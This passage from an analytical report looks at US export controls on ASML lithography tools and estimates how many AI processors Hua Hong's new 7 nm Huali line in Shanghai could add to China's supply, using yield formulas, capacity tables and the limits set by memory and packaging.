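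China could retaliate by further limiting exports of raw materials that American and European manufacturers need. Under decrees that Beijing adopted in 2026, a foreign company also risks severe punishment if it drops a contract because another country's sanctions require it to. If ASML had a contract to maintain a machine at Fab 6 and Washington refused the licence, ASML would have to break either American or Chinese rules, and it has staff and assets in both countries. The softer servicing rule reduces this risk only if Washington grants the licences.

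### Whether a ban speeds up Chinese toolmaking

ASML has repeatedly called the MATCH Act a bad idea that would speed up the development of Chinese equipment. The company has an obvious motive, since the act would cost it billions of dollars, but its argument deserves a serious answer.

A new toolmaker can find and fix the faults in an unproven machine only if foundries risk expensive wafers on it. A foundry that can buy from ASML has little reason to take that risk, but a ban would leave it no choice. ASML's case against a ban is stronger than Nvidia's similar case for selling AI chips to China, because Chinese toolmakers were short of customers for their advanced machines in 2026, while Chinese chipmakers already had more orders than they could fill.

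Some of the history fits this argument. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report which found that Chinese companies had benefited from the American restrictions. Aishengna, which makes China's immersion machines, was founded in August 2023, ten months after the first countrywide controls. Hua Hong moved closer to Chinese toolmakers in the months after the April letters.

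This does not prove that the restrictions were the cause. Beijing was paying for a domestic equipment industry long before 2022, and Hua Hong had worked with AMEC for years. AMEC reached 5 nm lines by selling to foreign customers who could also buy American etchers, so a company can improve without a protected market. Aishengna began production while ASML could still sell some immersion machines in China. If China develops substitutes even when it can buy foreign equipment, continued sales will not prevent them, which is roughly what Moolenaar argues.

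ASML's argument is weakest on timing. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+, and plants in China now have more than 300. At an assumed average of $70 million each, $13 billion would buy about 185 machines, or roughly 85 a year. Even if the 20 machines that Aishengna reportedly planned for 2027 all worked, they would replace less than a quarter of a year's imports. China has also had seven years to replace EUV machines since the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019, and SMIC still makes its best chips without them.

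Critics also warn that Chinese companies would take apart and copy their ASML machines if they could no longer get them serviced. The companies can already do that, and with more than 300 machines in the country, they can spare one. The difficult part is making the components, such as the lenses, which Chinese developers reportedly still get from Germany. Both April versions of the MATCH Act restrict components as well as finished machines, and both treat Chinese toolmakers as restricted customers. The act would therefore bring SiCarrier and Aishengna more orders but make it harder for them to fill those orders.

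A strict version of the restrictions would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips for several years and might strengthen its toolmakers after that. Huali very likely already has the few immersion machines it needs to start production, so a ban on new ones would hardly affect that stage. Starting production would depend much more on whether Washington let ASML's engineers keep the existing machines calibrated.

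## December 2026: how many AI chips the line could add, and whether it is running

At 3,000 wafers a month, Huali could make enough dies each year for about 1.2 million processors the size of Huawei's Ascend 950, if its defect rate were about as low as SMIC's appears to be. Almost none of these processors could have reached customers in 2026, and a memory shortage could leave many of the dies unused after that. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that the line has begun volume production.

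### From wafers to processors

For a planned capacity of "a few thousand" wafers a month, 3,000 is a reasonable figure to work with. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, and subtracting it removes the incomplete dies around the edge.

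Defects then ruin some of the dies. If they fall at random and a single one is enough to ruin a die, then

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

with the area in square centimetres and the defect density in fatal defects per square centimetre. Multiplying the two gives the average number of defects on a die, and the formula turns that average into the chance that a die has none.

The Ascend 950 has two compute dies of about 400 mm² (4 cm²) each. With an assumed 0.2 defects per cm², the calculation for a 300 mm wafer is:

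- Whole dies per wafer: 176.7 − 33.3 ≈ 143
- Yield: e^(−4 × 0.2) ≈ 45%
- Working dies per wafer: 143 × 0.45 ≈ 64, enough for 32 processors
- Processors per year: 32 × 3,000 × 12 ≈ 1.2 million

The older Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each. A wafer has room for 80 of these dies and 26% of them work, so the same line would make about 380,000 processors a year. The 910C uses about two thirds more silicon than the 950, but each wafer produces a third as many processors.

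A new line usually has more defects than an established one. The table repeats the calculation with worse defect densities.

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 400 mm² die | Processors a year, Ascend 950 size | Yield, 665 mm² die | Processors a year, Ascend 910C size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 1,160,000 | 26% | 380,000 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 780,000 | 14% | 200,000 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 350,000 | 4% | 52,000 |
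| 0.7 | 6% | 160,000 | 1% | 14,000 |

If defect density rose from 0.2 to 0.5 per cm², the line would make 70% fewer working processors of the smaller type and 86% fewer of the larger. Huawei therefore had good reason to shrink its dies, and a new foundry would do well to start with small ones.

The first row assumes that Huali performs about as well as SMIC. Its 26% yield for the larger die is within the 20 to 30% that best fits the reports about SMIC's large AI dies. However, the 45 to 50% reported for SMIC's much smaller phone processors would imply about 0.7 defects per cm². At that density almost no large dies would work, so the simple formula cannot fit both sets of reports. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the formula predicts, and Huawei can sell some dies that have broken cores, so the formula probably understates how many large dies Huali could sell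 at a given defect density.

Output also depends on the process Huali can use. According to Epoch AI, the 950's dies are made on N+3, SMIC's newest process. The same logic circuits take up about 22% more area on the older N+2. If Huali can only match N+2, a die like the 950's would be roughly 490 mm², and at 0.2 defects per cm² the line would make about 780,000 processors a year instead of 1.2 million. The actual loss would be a little smaller, because some parts of a chip, such as its external connections, hardly shrink from one process to the next.

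All these results are proportional to the line's capacity. The best case in the table would be about 770,000 processors at 2,000 wafers a month and about 1.9 million at 5,000.

### What this output would be worth

In the best case, the chips made in a year would have roughly as much computing power as the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in November. A few thousand wafers a month could therefore matter a good deal inside China.

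Huali's line would matter much less worldwide. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's theoretical speed with that of Nvidia's older H100. It estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000. In the best case, Huali's line would add about 590,000 a year, equal to two thirds of Huawei's total but only 2.5% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI warns that Huawei's chips probably lag further behind in practice than in theoretical speed, because Huawei's software is less mature.

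### Why capacity at the end of 2026 is not output in 2026

Even if Huali had all its planned capacity by the end of 2026, finished processors would come months later. JP Morgan estimates this lag at about eight months for SMIC. Epoch AI allows five months for the memory wafers used in the same processors, which is a reasonable optimistic estimate for the whole production chain.

If it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing a processor, Huali would have had to start the wafer by the end of July 2026 to finish by the end of December. If it takes eight months, the wafer would have had to be started by the end of April. According to a single source, Biren's first prototypes were still in the plant in April. Huali may have finished some test chips in 2026, but it is very unlikely to have added noticeably to China's supply of AI processors that year.

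How many AI chips the line adds in 2027 depends mostly on how quickly it improves. Suppose Huali runs 3,000 wafers a month from January 2027, all for processors the size of the 950.

| Time from wafer to processor | First finished processors | 2027 output at 0.2 defects per cm² | 2027 output at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five months | June 2027 | 680,000 | 200,000 |
| Eight months | September 2027 | 390,000 | 120,000 |

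The lower right corner is more realistic for a new line, but even that is generous because it assumes that customers are ready to fill the line from its first month. Few customers order in quantity before they have tested a finished prototype.

### How much SMIC and China can already make

How much 3,000 wafers would matter depends on how many China already produces, and published estimates of that number differ by more than a factor of two. The highest is in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

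| Origin of the estimate | What it covers | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, February 2026, in TrendForce | China, "relatively advanced chips" | Fewer than 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| Tom's Hardware, 2026 | Combined capacity at 22 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025, 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026 |

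Patel and colleagues call their figures conservative, yet they attribute more than twice as many wafers to one company as Nikkei does to the whole country. Part of the difference may be that Nikkei wrote about output, while SemiAnalysis estimated capacity. A plant that is still installing machines or struggling with a new process makes fewer wafers than it could in theory. But the figures from Tom's Hardware also include 14 and 22 nm chips. If those figures are right, SMIC can have 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm only by making hardly anything at 14 or 22 nm.

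The number of wafers needed for known products provides another check on the estimates. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, about 1.07 million of them 950s and the rest 910Cs. Making them would take about 6,100 wafers a month at 0.2 defects per cm². Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones a year. If 30 million of them contain a 137 mm² processor, like the Kirin 9020, and 70% of the dies work, the phones need another 7,800 wafers a month, bringing the total to about 14,000. With worse yields (0.3 defects per cm² for the Ascends, and half the phone dies working), the total rises to about 22,000. Cambricon and SMIC's other customers would add several thousand.

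This rough calculation, which uses an assumed number of phones, gives a total of perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. That is closer to Nikkei's figure than to SemiAnalysis's 60,000. Complaints about a shortage of capacity at SMIC also suggest the lower figure, because with 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, SMIC could supply all of these products and leave half of its capacity idle.

Huali's 3,000 wafers would add at least 15% to Nikkei's estimate of China's capacity, but only about 5% to SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity in 2026. The new line therefore matters more if Nikkei's lower estimate is right.

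The line is small compared with the national target. China would have to add 80,000 wafers a month to get from 20,000 to 100,000, and Huali's first 3,000 would be less than 4% of that increase. SMIC would have to provide much of the growth. It planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to another report summarised by TrendForce, but doubling from Nikkei's figure would still leave it below 40,000 wafers a month. Plants linked to Huawei could add more. Patel and colleagues mention reports that these plants' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026, but there is no visible sign that this has happened.

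### Huawei's targets and the competition for wafers

Published targets for Huawei's 2026 production look inconsistent, partly because some count dies and others count finished processors. According to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910C processors in 2026, roughly twice as many as the year before, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Each 910C has two dies, so the 910Cs alone would use 1.2 million. If every Ascend processor had two, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 processors.

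Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* explains that Bloomberg's numbers included dies Huawei already had in stock and relied on Huawei's own yield estimates. So they were not a forecast of SMIC's 2026 output either.

By 2026, Huawei was reportedly planning 750,000 of the 950PR alone. Epoch AI's median estimate for all types of Ascend chip is 1.5 million, which matches the number the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. That many chips would require about 3 million dies, almost twice the number in Bloomberg's report. The change to smaller dies probably explains much of the increase, because a wafer yields three times as many working dies at the 950's size as at the 910C's.

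Huawei also needs more dies from Chinese foundries because it is losing another source, its stock of dies made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought the wafers through another company, Sophgo. TechInsights later took several 910Cs apart and concluded that TSMC had made the dies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out by about the middle of 2026. At 0.2 defects per cm², a line with 3,000 wafers a month would need almost four years to make 2.9 million working dies of that size.

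Other Chinese designers want the same capacity. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, about 41% of the market, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in a note on Biren by the brokerage CMB International (招银国际). Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends that year, so its Chinese rivals together shipped roughly as many cards. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this limited capacity as a more immediate obstacle for China than its ability to design chips.

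Huawei is SMIC's largest customer for 7 nm chips, and TrendForce names Cambricon, MetaX and Biren among the smaller designers hoping for a larger share as SMIC expands. AI processors also compete with phone processors for SMIC's capacity. In 2025, SemiAnalysis found that SMIC gave only a fairly small part of that capacity to Huawei's Ascend AI dies, because small phone dies made better business sense.

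Even 500 wafers a month at Huali would be valuable to one of these smaller designers, though they would make little difference to Huawei. With two 400 mm² dies per processor, that many wafers would be enough for 190,000 processors a year at 0.2 defects per cm², or 58,000 at 0.5.

### When extra wafers add no finished processors

A processor needs working dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a package that connects them. The scarcest of these limits output, and in 2025 it was HBM. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, but expected Huawei to ship only about 805,000 Ascends, including those with TSMC dies. The remaining dies would go unused until Huawei got more HBM. More wafers from a second foundry would only have added to these unused dies.

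HBM is difficult to make because it consists of several stacked memory chips, connected vertically through the silicon. Until the end of 2024 Huawei could buy it from South Korea. The US government announced its controls on 2 December 2024 and gave exporters until 31 December to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total stock at 13 million. A 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million processors. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

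China's own production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing from a low level. SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that CXMT, the country's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. It concluded that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascend chips without more foreign HBM.

Huawei appears to have found a way around part of this limit. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the ordinary type in phones and laptops, which is slower but much easier to make. In the first stage of answering a question, an AI model processes the whole prompt at once. This takes a lot of computing but relatively little traffic to and from memory, so slower memory does less harm. Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage and can save its HBM for the 950DT, which has the same compute dies. Epoch AI's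 estimate for 2026 shows how much this choice matters:

| Processor | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | No HBM, probably similar to LPDDR |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller maker XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. But the general picture doesn't depend on them, since half of the total uses no HBM and less than a fifth uses Chinese HBM.

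For Huali, the type of processor therefore matters as much as the number of wafers. If Huawei used all of the line's output for 950DTs, it would need HBM for 1.16 million processors, nearly five times as many as Epoch AI thinks Chinese suppliers could support in 2026. Most of the dies would have no memory. If Huawei made 950PRs instead, it would need only the more plentiful kind of memory, and each pair of working dies would have a good chance of becoming a finished processor.

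Ordinary memory is not abundant either. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, describes Huawei's reported joint project with SwaySure as an attempt to ease shortages of DRAM, which includes both LPDDR and HBM. A new plant takes years to build, so this one is unlikely to help much in 2027.

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis blame HBM for holding Chinese AI chips back, while Tom's Hardware and DIGITIMES emphasise SMIC's wafers. These views can be partly reconciled, because the constraint can differ between products. Huawei has to ration HBM for the 950DT, but the 950PR needs no HBM, and demand for it exceeds even its planned output. Smaller designers may have memory but be unable to get wafers from SMIC. Huali's wafers would be most useful to those designers and for processors like the 950PR.

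The HBM shortage should ease as CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to assign 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, then 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Other Chinese chip designers will take a growing share of that HBM. Epoch AI still expects HBM to limit Huawei's production through 2028, though less severely each year. If Huali's output grows at the same time, fewer of its dies will have to wait for HBM.

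Huawei could also use more computing dies with the same amount of memory. This would suit calculations that need little memory traffic, and would require more wafers. Epoch AI notes that the bottleneck could then move from memory to SMIC's output, which would make a second foundry much more useful.

### Packaging

A single bad connection can ruin a whole package, including the good dies and memory in it. To estimate how much memory Huawei used in earlier years, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. If the same share of packages made with Huali's dies worked, the best case would fall from 1.16 million processors a year to about 930,000.

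Packaging is probably less of an obstacle than memory, because China has a large, experienced packaging industry, including JCET and Tongfu. But Huawei is asking more of it each year. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects a better process to provide only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre, so Huawei will have to fit much more silicon into each package. Larger packages give assemblers more chances to make an expensive mistake. They also use more of each wafer per processor, so any foundry would make fewer processors from the same number of wafers.

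### Signs of production since March

No customer has named Huali as the source of a 7 nm product, and no published teardown has found a chip from the line. None of the reports on Hua Hong's results in the second half of 2026 mentions 7 nm output. The reported target was the end of the year, so this does not mean that Huali has missed it.

Hua Hong's listed company had a very good year, but that isn't a sign of progress at 7 nm. Its second-quarter profit was $38.6 million, almost five times as much as a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). Its chairman, Peng Bai, credited the "AI wave" but called the company a "specialty-process foundry". AI data centres need many supporting chips, such as those that manage power, and an analyst told the newspaper that these mostly use processes of 28 nm and above. Li's *Hua Hong Grace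 eyes silicon photonics expansion* (2026) reports record revenue in the third quarter and a 147% rise in profit. The company was expanding in power management and in silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data between chips.

These results would look much the same whether or not the 7 nm line was running, because Fab 6 probably belongs to the unlisted part of the group. Future results are unlikely to show whether the line is running either.

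State media have also been silent. In September, Ma surveyed China's recent advances in chips, including memory from CXMT, etching by Naura and processors from Huawei, without mentioning Hua Hong. A newspaper promoting national progress might have reported volume production at Huali, but it might also have stayed quiet because publicity could bring new American restrictions. SMIC kept quiet about its first 7 nm chips for a year.

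The article mentions MetaX's C600 processor, which entered mass production in May. SMIC is far more likely than Huali to be making it, because Huali was reportedly still making prototypes in March. MetaX's next series, the C700, was still in development in September and could in principle use Huali's line later.

### Huawei's reported move from SMIC

The most important claim since March is Reuters' April report that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. No later public report shows that the move has begun. Even if Huawei had decided in April, it would first have had to adapt its designs, make prototypes and test them.

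Huawei's release schedule suggests which processors the line could make. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If JP Morgan's figure of eight months from first wafers to release still applies, a foundry had to start making the 960DT by about the middle of 2026. That foundry was almost certainly SMIC, since Huali had little time to prepare. Production of the 960PR would start between about November 2026 and January 2027, when Huali's line was due to be ready.

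Epoch AI expects both versions of the Ascend 960 to use the N+3 process. Huali could help make them only if it had that process or a compatible one, as it might under the licence that Ahmad and Wagner describe. Huawei would take less risk by giving a new foundry an older, simpler product, such as a 910-series die. But those dies need HBM, and they are so large that an immature line would produce very few good ones. A 950PR die would be harder to print, but it would have a better yield and be easier to pair with memory. Huawei might instead start by moving phone processors to Huali. That would free wafers at SMIC for Ascend chips, though the new Shanghai line would not make any AI chips itself.

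### Biren's prototypes and results

Biren needs Huali more than Huawei does. It lost access to TSMC soon after Washington put it on the Entity List in 2023, as Dawn reported, and it has to compete with much larger customers at SMIC. Its Hong Kong listing in early 2026 raised 5.6 billion yuan, so it can afford to try a design on a second line.

According to CMB International, Biren's current BR166 combines first-generation dies with four units of DRAM in one package. Biren began mass production of two versions in August 2025 and of a third in December. Huali only started its 7 nm research that year, so Biren must have had another supplier for these chips.

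The next generation, the BR20X, is a better candidate for the tape-out that Reuters reported. Biren completed the chip's early design work in 2025 and was then preparing the physical layout for tape-out, which fits the timing of the Reuters report. However, neither Reuters nor CMB International connects the BR20X with Huali. Biren might instead have adapted one of its older dies, which would make it easier to tell whether a fault came from the design or the new process.

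Whichever chip it was, a single correction to the design would have delayed the revised version until at least November. Biren could therefore be on schedule in December and still have no product from the line to sell. No public information shows how the prototypes performed.

Even so, Biren's sales have grown very quickly. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $183.9 million, up nearly 2,000% from a year earlier (Hart 2026, *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*). That percentage exaggerates the recent growth because Biren sold very little in early 2025. The Bamboo Works, a news site that covers Chinese companies, puts revenue in the second half of 2025 at about 976 million yuan and calculated that Biren's forecast for the first half of 2026 was 18 to 33% higher. Biren also expected its adjusted loss for the first half of 2026 to shrink to between 290 and 360 million yuan.

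Biren's results for the first half of 2026 are too early to include any revenue from chips made at Huali, but they show that Biren has customers who would buy more chips if it could get them made. Huali's output could first make a noticeable difference in Biren's 2027 results, though outsiders could attribute that difference to Huali only if Biren says which foundry it uses.

A teardown might provide evidence sooner, but that evidence may be hard to interpret. If Huali has copied N+2 or N+3 closely, its chips will have nearly the same dimensions as SMIC's, and analysts would need a foundry's mark on the die or some small difference in materials to tell them apart. Huawei could also sell the same processor with dies from both companies. Huali's first chips might therefore be on sale for some time before anyone outside the companies recognised them.
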